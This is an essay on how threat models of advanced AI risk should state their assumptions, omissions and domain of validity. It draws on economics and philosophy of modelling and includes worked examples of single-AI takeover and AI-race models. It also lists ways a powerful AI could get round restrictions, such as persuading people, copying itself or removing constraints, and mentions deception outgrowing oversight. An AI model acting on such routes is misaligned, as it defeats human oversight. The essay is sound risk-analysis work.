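# How threat models for advanced AI should declare their simplifying assumptions

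## What a threat model is and how it gets simplified

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, using words, a diagram or mathematics. In security work, the harm is usually something a person intends, such as breaking into a network or poisoning a water supply, and the threat model sets out the route this person would take. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows this usage and describes threat modelling as tracing the path from a source of danger to a harm intended by an adversary, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist organisation. It adds that others, including the US standards institute NIST, also count threats that involve no adversary.

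People who work on AI safety use the term in the wider sense. In *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on the research website Alignment Forum, Dougherty and Pfau define a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The harm can be deliberate, as in a burglar's plan, or accidental. For example, a company with decent aims may train a system that picks up a goal its makers never wanted and causes damage as a result.

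### What goes into one

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the best-known division of a threat model in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. He splits it into a development model, which describes how a powerful AI system comes to exist, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

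Shah's slides show what goes wrong when a threat model lacks either its development model or its risk model. The utility maximiser, an imagined system that always picks the action scoring highest on some measure of value, has a familiar risk model in which it makes plans and seeks power, survival and resources. This risk model also suggests remedies, such as building systems that maximise less hard or having them learn the right goal from human behaviour. But there is no development model to indicate how likely anyone is to build such a system, and the slide has a typed shrug in place of an answer. Deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward) and language models have the opposite problem. Either could plausibly lead to powerful AI, but without an account of how they go wrong, there is no basis for suggesting remedies, and the slide has a second shrug in their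 place.

Shah's own threat model has both halves. In it, neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic, and the system adapts by using its general reasoning. It still has a large effect on the world but no longer does what people want. Shah also asks that both halves rest on the same notion of AI. An author can easily break this rule by arguing from language models that powerful AI is near and then from perfect maximisers that it is deadly, without showing that language models would turn into perfect maximisers.

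In *Threat Model Literature Review*, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) applied this division to published work, including a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, gives each a probability and arrives at about 5% by 2070. They criticized the report for having no development model, which they thought made it hard to derive concrete research questions or to assess the 65% Carlsmith gives his first claim, that building such systems becomes possible and affordable.

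Touzet and colleagues instead define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. A well-formed scenario describes the initial hazard and the conditions it needs, puts the intermediate events in causal order, identifies the barriers that may hold or fail, and ends with a stated harm. Estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to the steps. They want the two combined because decision-makers need the scenario to understand the risk fully and the estimate to compare it with other risks. By this standard, a score on a test of hacking skill is an input to a risk model, which must also specify who would attack whom and what might stop them.

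A threat model can therefore have both of Shah's halves and still contain no estimate at all.

### Leaving things out and stating things falsely

Suppose that an author wants to model the danger from a single misaligned AI, that is, a system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. One company trains one system. The probability that it acquires such a goal is 40%. If it does, the probability that it gets an opportunity to seize resources beyond human control is 50%. If it gets the opportunity, the attempt succeeds with a probability of 25%. The chance of catastrophe is then

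0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%.

These figures are invented for illustration, but the setting comes from a threat model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a single company trains a single model, "Alex", and later deploys many copies of it.

The invented model has no rival AI systems, and the system's goal never changes after the system acquires it. These are two different kinds of simplification.

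The missing rivals are an *omission*, something real that the author leaves out without saying anything false about it. The unchanging goal is an *idealisation*, something the author states while knowing it is false. Companies retrain their systems, and training can change what a system pursues. Jones (2008), in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, discusses a way to distinguish the two that he takes from Steffen Ducheyne. A modeller who abstracts from a property leaves it out, while one who idealises replaces it with a different property. In the example, the author replaces a changeable goal with a constant one but leaves out the rivals without replacing them.

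The question in Jones's title is a fair one to ask of threat models, though. A calculation that leaves out rivals gives the same 5% as one that begins "there are no rivals", but the author claims something different in each. An author who leaves rivals out hasn't said whether they would matter, while one who states that there are none has said something false. A critic would test the first calculation by adding rivals and the second by correcting the false statement.

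Levy (2021), in *Idealization and abstraction*, argues that earlier accounts did not sufficiently allow for the difference between idealisation and error, and ties idealisation to the knowledge and intentions of the person doing it. For example, treating an AI system's goal as fixed is an error if the author believes that AI systems never change their goals, but an idealisation if the author knows they can and holds the goal fixed in order to study something else. The equation is the same in both cases, so readers can tell which it is only from a *declaration*, a written statement of what the model assumes, what it omits and where it applies.

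### Numbers and structure

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between parameter and structural assumptions. A *parameter assumption* is a choice of value for a quantity in the model. The 40% is one, and halving it halves the result, to 2.5%. A *structural assumption* is a choice of which things exist in the model and how they connect. Here the structure is one system and three steps, all of which have to happen.

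To estimate the effect of rivals, an author has to restructure the model rather than adjust its three numbers, and the result depends a good deal on how the rivals are modeled. If they act as watchdogs and block half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 5% falls to 2.5%. If there are five companies, each with a system that carries its own independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. So leaving rivals out may have made the original result too high or too low, and nothing in the original model shows which.

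More data does not fix this. Touzet and colleagues distinguish estimation error, which comes from a limited sample and normally shrinks as the sample grows, from approximation error, which comes from the simplified representation and remains however much data there is. They give the example of a model of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A naive modeller treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their first hundred failures before they design the next attempt, so the model understates the risk of an eventual breach, however precisely the past success rate is measured.

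Structural assumptions are also easier to miss because they do not appear as figures that a reader might question. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents Carlsmith's argument as an interactive program with a slider for each of the six probabilities. It includes estimates from AI safety researchers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report, and the median reviewer's figures implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. The table of estimates has blanks for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of breaking up the problem. A user who disagrees with a probability can move its slider, but an objection to the choice of six claims appears only as a blank, which is left out of the median.

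### Which simplifications matter

Every threat model is incomplete and most contain something false, so it is more useful to ask which simplifications the result depends on than to point out that they exist. The economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption *critical* if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the conclusion. An article from the Cato Institute illustrates his definition with the minimum wage. A minimum wage reduces employment in the standard model, where employers take the going wage as given, but can raise employment in the rival model, where employers can influence wages. The assumption about employers is critical in both models because the conclusion fails if the assumption is unrealistic.

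In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, Rodrik (2018) agrees with critics of his book that which assumptions are critical depends on the question. The single-AI model can probably leave out rivals if it is only used to ask whether a system with a fixed, unintended goal would have a use for more resources. It can't leave them out if it is used to estimate how likely a takeover is, as the spread from 2.5% to 23% showed. Similarly, the fixed goal is a critical assumption if the company would normally retrain the system before it had its opportunity, but a harmless one if the opportunity comes within days.

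That last point sketches a *domain of validity*, the conditions under which the author claims that the conclusion holds. For the single-AI model, the domain might be a period when one system is so far ahead that no other can interfere or pose a comparable danger, and which is too short for the system's makers to change its goal. The two simplifications do little damage under those conditions, but the 5% figure has no support outside them. Rodrik thinks that economists are also careless about this. He says that authors should attach a "model commentary", the philosopher Uskali Mäki's term for reflection on a model's intended targets and purposes, to every model but rarely do.

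### Cowen's challenge

What AI threat models assume became a public argument in May 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen appeared on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's interview podcast. According to the episode description, which he posted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

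*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces Cowen's more specific complaint about method. He had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end, and as far as he could find out, about twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one. For COVID and climate change, there were models that anyone could inspect and that researchers then tested against data. "Show us your models," he said. "Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those."

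Some readers took him up on it. One built a small model in which alignment first improves, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception outgrows human oversight. By this reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool, but not actual evidence. Another offered $300 for an explicit model of how much extra capability a self-improving system gets from the resources it invests, and gave two examples. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines yield the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run more efficiently, can also improve itself, but without explosive growth. The two examples differ in the shape of the curve relating investment to added capability. As a sanity check, the commenter wanted the model not to imply that an AI should have killed everyone in 1982. The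 commenter also remarked that several standard arguments about AI risk matter mostly where a single agent is likely to become stronger than everyone else combined. This condition is a domain of validity for those arguments, and it is close to the one for the single-AI model above.

Others thought the request misconceived. One compared it to going back ten million years and trying to model mathematically the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees pose to the descendants of ground sloths. With no trend to extrapolate, the commenter argued, the modeller would have to invent stories in which the chimpanzees' descendants develop weapons, and the result would no longer be the sort of model Cowen was asking for. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a commenter called any mathematical modelling at this stage "pretense of knowledge". Another pointed to Carlsmith's model but doubted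 that a chain in which every link must hold suits the subject. Hudson (2024), in *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, recalls first thinking that a modeller has enough degrees of freedom to get any answer, but offers a model anyway, adapted from the economists' textbook model of exchange.

Hudson's first thought has some merit. In the example above, three made-up steps and one decision about rivals changed a result by a factor of nine, and an author who wants a particular answer can look for a structure that yields it. But this is a much stronger objection to a number given alone than to a model that states its assumptions. A reader who can see that the 23% comes from five independent sources of danger knows exactly what to dispute. Rodrik makes a similar claim about economics, where models allow "agreement on what the disagreement is really about" even if nobody changes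 their mind. The sloth objection is harder to answer because it concerns things that nobody yet knows to put into the model, and an author cannot declare the omission of something nobody has thought of.

The dispute leaves four questions:

- When may an author leave out the rivals or hold the goal fixed, and when does doing so spoil the answer?
- What does the author have to write down, so that a reader can tell a deliberate simplification from an oversight?
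- Can several partial models, each of one route to harm, stand for the whole danger if the routes affect one another?
- How much can economics lend, with its long practice of reasoning from unrealistic assumptions, when the harm in question has never happened?

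## Deciding whether a simplified model can answer the question

An author first has to decide which question the model is meant to answer, because the critical assumptions differ from one question to the next. People mostly want a threat model to help them show that a mechanism is possible, check whether an argument is valid, find the direction of an effect, estimate a probability, or choose a policy.

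### Five jobs for a model

A model needs the least realism when the question is whether a mechanism is possible. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines a good example, the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model. Schelling asks the reader to scatter dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if enough of its neighbours, for example at least a third, are of its own kind. The reader moves each coin that fails this condition to the nearest empty square where it would meet it, and repeats this until every coin meets it. The coins nearly always end up sharply segregated, although the rule would have let them stay in fairly mixed neighbourhoods.

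A grid is an unrealistic model of a city, but it can still refute the claim that segregation must come from deliberate policy or strong prejudice, because one counterexample is enough. The author only has to include the mechanism and avoid programming the segregation in directly.

A simplified model can test whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) describes this use in evolutionary biology, where researchers use simple models to test the logic of verbal hypotheses and reveal hidden assumptions. For example, someone might argue that an AI system with an unintended goal will try to seize all resources because it would get more of what it wants if it controlled them. Suppose that a successful attempt is worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0, and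 continued work for the company 0.5. If an attempt has a 25% chance of success, its expected value is 0.25, so the system does better by staying at work. The premise is true in this model but the conclusion is false, so the argument needs another premise about what the system gets if it doesn't try.

The numbers can be invented here, but the model has to represent the premises as the argument's defenders mean them. A result that reproduces the argument's conclusion proves less than one that doesn't, because the author still has to find out whether the conclusion came from the premises or from something else in the model.

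Sugden's other example is useful for questions about the direction of an effect. George Akerlof imagined a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times as much to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay *p*, and no trade takes place at any price. If neither side knows the quality of individual cars, trade goes ahead.

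"The Market for 'Lemons'" describes a market in which no used cars sell. People do buy used cars, so the model can't forecast how many, but economists use it to show that trade shrinks as the sellers' advantage in information grows. An author who only needs the direction of an effect can get its size wrong but has to include every force strong enough to reverse the direction. Adding rival AIs to the single-AI model introduces two such forces, since rivals could block a takeover or attempt one themselves. An author who models only the blocking will conclude that rivals make the world safer, whether or not they do.

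Estimating a probability leaves much less room for error, since any forgotten safeguard or route to harm shifts the estimate. Small errors also compound. Raising each of the three probabilities in the single-AI model by a fifth, to 48%, 60% and 30%, increases the result from 5% to 8.6%, although no effect has changed direction. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, observe a similar divide within economics. Economists who want to explain something they can notice without measuring it prefer a model simple enough to grasp, while those who want to match measured quantities accept complications to get a closer fit.

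Choosing a policy usually requires even more of a model. The model has to include each option as something that can change, along with whatever else changes as a result, including how people react. Gibbard and Varian point out that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations, such as a changed economic environment. They argue, against Milton Friedman, that nobody should trust such an extrapolation without some connection between the accuracy of the assumptions and the accuracy of the conclusions. The choice is easier when one option does better than the others in every model that anyone finds plausible, because the decision-maker then doesn't need a probability.

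*Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), a paper about simulations of social phenomena, warns that a model used for a new purpose needs a new justification, even if its code is unchanged, and probably needs new checks or even rebuilding. With threat models, the likely mistake is to treat a model that shows what is possible as an estimate of how probable it is. For example, an author might multiply 40%, 50% and 25% to show how three steps combine, and a reader might take the resulting 5% as an estimate of the risk.

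### How a false model can teach anything

Gibbard and Varian call a model a story with a specified structure. The story is about firms or consumers in general, so it is neither true nor false until somebody applies it to a real case. We can deduce from it what would happen if certain assumptions were true. Why should anyone care about the result when those assumptions are false?

They give two replies. Some models are approximations, whose author distorts as little as possible and claims that the conclusions are roughly true because the assumptions are. Others are caricatures, whose author distorts on purpose to isolate or exaggerate one feature. Michael Spence, for instance, wanted to study how a college degree signals to employers what sort of person an applicant is, so he started with a model in which education has no effect on how well people work. He didn't think this was even nearly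 true, but a more accurate model might have made the signalling harder to see. The perfect utility maximiser of AI safety is also best understood as a caricature, in this case of goal-directed behaviour.

According to Gibbard and Varian, a caricature helps people understand the world if its conclusion also holds in a different caricature of the same thing. Their example is the textbook firm, which maximises profit perfectly and so exaggerates the skill of real managers. In other models, managers can make mistakes but badly run firms go out of business, and over the long run the industry behaves much as it would if every firm were perfect. The conclusion about the industry therefore doesn't depend on assuming perfect managers.

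Sugden objects that this reasoning supports conclusions only about models. He is fairly confident that Schelling's coins would also segregate on a board of triangles or hexagons, but a conclusion about a real city such as Baltimore needs further argument. Different models can also share a false assumption. If every model of a race to build AI has exactly one winner, their agreement is weak evidence about a race with several winners or none.

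Sugden himself thinks that a model like Schelling's describes a made-up parallel world rather than a stripped-down version of the real one, since removing details from Norwich would never leave a checkerboard. Readers reason from the made-up world to real cities by induction, much as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia expects it in Cleveland. They can do so with more confidence the more credible that world is. For Sugden, it is credible in the way a realistic novel is, when its assumptions fit one another and what people know about causes in the real world. He compares a model whose agents are hyper-rational in one place and follow rules of thumb in another to a novel in which somebody acts out of character. A threat model has this fault if its AI system plans a takeover flawlessly but never considers that its makers might be testing it, unless its author can explain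 the gap.

Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility and that no one has really succeeded in justifying induction. Threat models have a further weakness, because an AI takeover has never happened and so nobody can compare the model with a real one. Schelling's readers could see sharp segregation and shifting boundaries in American cities, as on his board, and the match gave them some reason to believe that the causes matched too. A threat modeller can only argue that a cause has a certain effect in the model, that the cause operates in the real world, and that the effect is therefore to be expected. People who disagree about AI risk often dispute the second step as well. So a credible threat model supports the claim that a takeover could happen much better than the claim that one will.

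### Ruling out models that cannot bear on the argument

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask whether a model contains the things that a particular argument is about. This is a more modest requirement than resembling the world, but a model that doesn't meet it is no use for evaluating that argument, however good it is otherwise.

They introduce the test with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. Alice and Bob could look for a realistic model that predicts the whole flight, but that might require differential calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented. So they settle for a model that lets them evaluate Bob's argument.

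The test has three steps. First, Bob states his argument one premise at a time. Then he and Alice work out what a model needs to represent each premise. To represent aim, it needs the directions of the Moon and the rocket. To represent the Moon's escape, it needs a Moon whose position changes, and to represent speed, it needs the time the rocket takes to reach the Moon's original position. Finally, they reject every model that lacks any of these. They reject a drawing with a stationary Moon but keep a crude drawing with a moving Moon, although both are wildly inaccurate.

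The crude drawing that passes the test is still inadequate, because it doesn't give the Moon's diameter and so can't be used to tell a near miss from a hit. Kovarik and colleagues use this example to show that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Failing the test rules a model out for the argument at hand, but passing only means that the model hasn't been ruled out yet. Evaluating Bob's argument also doesn't settle whether the rocket will hit the Moon, since it could hit or miss for reasons he never mentioned.

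They then apply the test to the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. The argument they examine has four premises:

- People cannot fully specify what they value, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
- An AI with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
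- Disruption taken far enough kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings.
- Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI fail by default, because the world offers many ways around them. If its makers draw a chalk circle around a robot and tell it to stay inside, the robot can talk a person into acting for it, build a helper, rub out the chalk, or do something they never thought of.

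Each premise yields a condition, labelled NC for "necessary condition". The last condition has four versions, one for each of the robot's ways out, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

| Condition | What the model must contain | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Humans, happiness, harm and the like as things made up of simpler parts, not as basic ingredients | Fails: a model in which the AI has two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
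| NC2 | An environment in which the AI can modify or dismantle virtually anything | Fails: Gather Town, a virtual conference venue with many parts, all of them inert |
| NC3 | Outcomes that stand for human extinction | Fails: the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where a crash might at most mean the captain's death |
| NC4.1 | Other agents, or powerful optimising processes, that react flexibly | Passes: the negotiation game Diplomacy, played against smart humans |
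| NC4.2 | A way for the AI to copy itself | Passes: Core War, in which programs compete for control of a virtual computer |
| NC4.3 | Restrictions that exist inside the environment, where the AI can get at them | Fails: thought experiments that place an AI's utility function somewhere outside the universe |
| NC4.4 | Workings that the AI's designer does not know about | Passes, to a limited degree: Coast Runners, where an AI exploited the game by going in circles |

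Two more conditions apply whatever the argument is. Under NC0, the author must have designed or chosen the model mainly because it is a reasonably accurate picture of its subject. The mathematical game of chess meets this condition as a model of two people playing chess but fails it as a metaphor for war between medieval kingdoms. The condition concerns how the author arrived at the model. An author who stipulates a world where advanced AI is impossible would fail it even if that turned out to be true, because nobody knows that yet.

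The other is a solvability condition, labeled FS. For any goal of interest, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world and a Newtonian simulation of it do not. A model that fails only this condition can still be used for experiments, but not for proofs.

FS is in tension with NC1 to NC4, because each of those conditions makes a model richer and therefore harder to solve. This leads Kovarik and colleagues to suggest that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods. The test is useful even to someone who doubts that conclusion, as the single-AI model shows. That model takes "acquires an unintended goal" as a basic ingredient with a probability of 40%, and "catastrophe" is a label on its last step. It contains no people and nothing to dismantle. It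 therefore cannot help anyone decide whether badly specified goals lead to extinction, because its author assumed an answer before multiplying the probabilities.

The test is somewhat flexible, because the conditions depend on which argument the author picks. Kovarik and colleagues allow that one might split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. A model in which nobody can die can't be used to evaluate the whole argument, but one might still learn something from it about how hard it is to specify a goal. The author then has to limit the claim to that part of the argument.

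### A race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model simple enough to solve on paper. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

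A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners when µ is large. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

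Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the expected gain is *se*ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*.

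If each team knows only its own capability *x*, stronger teams choose more safety than weaker ones. Each team's equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1.

If everyone knows everything, the best team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while the leader's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if the lead is larger than *e*.

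For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Weight of skill µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether private or full knowledge is safer depends on how much skill counts and how much enmity there is. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which seldom happens when skill counts for a lot. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong leader takes risks too if the runner-up is close behind, and that is more common than every team being weak. But when skill counts for little and enmity is low, as in the bottom row, full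 knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

The model succeeds in showing how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can make one more likely simply by learning about one another, which refutes the claim that openness *must* make a race safer. If its other assumptions hold, it also predicts whether risk rises or falls when teams go from ignorance to knowledge. One of those assumptions, complete ignorance, is probably out of date. Armstrong and colleagues justified it by arguing that research teams in 2013 did not know how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, and so could not judge their own capability. An author applying the result to companies that now publish their systems' test scores would need a new justification.

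The model cannot estimate a probability, because nobody has measured µ or *e* and the 42% describes two imaginary teams. It also cannot help with the argument about badly specified goals, because it fails NC1 by treating disaster as a basic event that occurs with probability 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues say openly that they assume a definite probability of disaster, which rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. That simplification is legitimate for a question about incentives.

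Armstrong and colleagues stretch the model when they draw policy advice from it. They suggest building trust between teams to reduce enmity, and encouraging teams to share what they know when skill counts for little and enmity is low, but to keep it to themselves otherwise. In a footnote, they concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The model leaves out this connection because its enmity and knowledge settings vary independently. Including it could reverse the advice. In the middle row of the table, moving from full to private knowledge cuts the danger from 23% to 19%. If the secrecy also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the danger would instead rise to 33%. Anyone who wanted to recommend secrecy would first have to find out how much distrust it causes.

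## What to write down about assumptions and omissions

A reader who skips Armstrong and colleagues' footnote on secrecy and trust may come away with a policy that makes the race more dangerous. A good declaration makes that mistake harder. It first states the question the author built the model to answer and the model's domain of validity, then lists the assumptions, most important first, and finally the omissions.

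### An entry for each assumption

An author should record seven things about each assumption. For the fixed goal in the single-AI model, the entry might look like this, with an invented retraining schedule:

| What to write | Entry for the fixed goal |
|---|---|
| A sentence that could be false | Retraining does not change the system's goal between the day the system acquires it and its first opportunity to seize resources. |
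| Its kind | Domain: the model applies only to periods short enough for this to hold. |
| Why the author made it | Focus: the model is about how three steps combine, and retraining would add a fourth. |
| The evidence for it | The company retrains its systems every six months. Nobody knows how long an opportunity takes to arise. |
| Which way the result moves if it fails | Down if retraining removes unintended goals (to 2.5% if it removes half of them in time). Up if it gives such goals to systems that had none. |
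| Which conclusions rest on it | The 5% estimate, but not the claim that a system with such a goal would have a use for more resources. |
| What observation would retire it | The company starts retraining every week. |

"The model takes a simplified view of AI goals" would be useless as an opening sentence, because no observation could count against it.

Authors simplify for four main reasons, and readers should respond to each differently. Some authors leave out a detail to focus on something else. They could have included it, so a reader can reasonably ask for a version that has it. Others simplify for tractability, because the model would otherwise be too hard to solve, and then there may be no such version. The 40% in the single-AI model probably reflects ignorance of the true value, so a reader should ask for a range. Authors may also simplify for security, because the true value or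 mechanism would help an attacker.

The evidence for an assumption belongs next to it, because otherwise readers can't tell what the author found out from what they decided. *Guidance on good practice in conducting scientific assessments in animal health* warns that without full documentation, the distinction between facts and the modeller's value judgements may blur. For example, if a threat modeller counts an event as a catastrophe only when it kills more than a million people, the entry should call that threshold a choice, because no evidence could establish it.

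Knowing the direction of an error is sometimes more useful than knowing its size. If a model estimates a 5% probability and every simplification in it makes the danger look smaller than it is, the author can defend "at least 5%" without knowing the true probability, and that may be enough for a decision. A single assumption that errs the other way, or whose direction nobody knows, can undermine that lower bound. An author who doesn't know the direction can write "unknown", but shouldn't leave the direction out. Finding out how much an assumption changes the result takes separate tests.

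### Three kinds of unrealistic assumption

The kinds come from the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who was replying to Milton Friedman. Friedman had defended economists by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981) argued in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* that Friedman reached this view by failing to distinguish three kinds of assumption.

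A *negligibility assumption* is a claim that some factor has hardly any effect on the thing under study. For example, a model of AI-written phishing might set the cost of writing a message to zero because the real cost, a fraction of a cent, would barely change the number of victims. A *domain assumption* specifies where the model applies, as when the single-AI model is restricted to periods in which no rival can interfere. A *heuristic assumption* is an initial simplification that the modeller means to relax later. A modeller might begin by treating phishing attempts as independent draws and then add attackers who learn from failure.

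"There are no rival AI systems" may mean that rivals exist but hardly matter, that the model is only for situations without them, or that the author will add them in the next version. The author should give the reader evidence that the effect of rivals is small in the first case, a way to tell whether the model applies to a real situation in the second, and the next version in the third. Authors can most easily abuse the third kind, the heuristic assumption, because nobody can refute a promise to add something later.

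Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, argues that Musgrave's kinds of assumption are really reasons for making an assumption. He also replaces the heuristic kind with the *tractability assumption*, which an author makes because the problem is harder or impossible to solve without it. His main example is the economist Robert Solow's method for measuring productivity growth, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Solow needed marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, but had no data on it. He therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used prices instead.

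Productivity growth measured in this way rose in booms and fell in recessions. Another economist, Hall, later dropped the assumption of perfect competition and concluded that the pattern was at least partly spurious, because Solow's method had counted changes related to the gap between price and marginal cost as changes in productivity. An assumption Solow made to get the calculation done had helped produce the pattern. Similarly, a threat modeller who assumes that events are independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied, may reach a finding that is partly a product of that assumption.

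Hall himself had to assume that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations. Hindriks classifies this as a negligibility assumption for Hall, who didn't think productivity shocks were an important source of economic fluctuations. Economists who thought these shocks were important could have made the assumption only for tractability, if at all. Users of the single-AI model could differ over rivals in the same way. A user who expects a single company to pull far ahead can call the rivals' effect negligible, but one who expects five close competitors would be leaving them out only to simplify the arithmetic, and should not quote the 5%.

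### Choosing which omissions to name

Readers can dispute a written assumption, but omissions leave no trace in the model, so the author has to look for them. The four obvious places to look are actors, feedbacks, other mechanisms and time.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) gives an example of a threat model that leaves out an important actor. It describes the usual threat model for bioweapons, in which a developer releases an open-source AI system and terrorists use it to build a weapon. This makes open release look dangerous. But Ngo points out that most of the worst bioweapons have probably come from state militaries. Those states will have AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and open systems are useful for defence. Someone worried about states might therefore want more openness, and many conclusions from the terrorist model "might totally flip".

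Ngo makes this point briefly in a short talk and gives no numbers, but invented ones can show what the reversal depends on. Suppose that, before counting any help to defenders, terrorists would carry out one successful attack per century if AI systems stayed closed and three if they were open. Suppose also that open systems help defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With terrorists alone, openness raises the number of successful attacks from 1 to 1.5. If states would also carry out four attacks per century either way, closed systems give 1 + 4 = 5 successful attacks and open ones give half of 3 + 4, or 3.5, so openness is now safer. But if open systems help defenders stop only a tenth of attacks, openness gives 6.3 and closed systems remain safer. Adding states therefore reverses the advice only if openness also helps defenders a lot, so the two sides should argue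 about how much it helps them.

No list of omissions can be complete, so an author needs a rule for choosing which to include. A workable rule is to name an omission if someone who knows the subject could explain in a sentence or two how adding the missing factor would change the answer to the model's question. In a model used to decide about open release, leaving out states would meet this test, but leaving out the terrorists' choice of laboratory glassware probably wouldn't. The author should also say how they searched for omissions, for instance whom they asked and which of the four places they never examined. Critics can then see where to start looking for others, though this won't uncover omissions that nobody has imagined.

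The omissions that the philosopher Adam Bales names in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) illustrate the rule. The paper describes how harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality could make one another worse until together they cause an existential catastrophe. Bales notes that his list of harms isn't exhaustive and leaves out another mechanism, AI's effects on the climate. He also leaves out AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, and feedbacks that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

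Under the rule, the benefits and the helpful feedbacks matter much more than the climate. Bales only needs enough harms to interact, so adding another would not weaken his case, whereas a strong enough helpful feedback could stop the catastrophe. Yet he concedes only in a footnote that evaluating his model requires asking whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms, and he puts the helpful feedbacks in another footnote. In the main text, by contrast, he states that he finished the paper on 15 February 2025 and that readers should treat his survey of harms as a snapshot.

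### Forms from other fields

Modellers in other fields have already designed forms for some of this. ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") is a standard format for describing agent-based models, which are computer simulations of individuals that each follow their own rules. Ecologists first proposed it in 2006. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the latest version and suggests that most of it would suit any simulation model.

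The format has seven elements:

1. the model's purpose and the patterns used to judge it
2. its entities, their variables, and the scales of time and space
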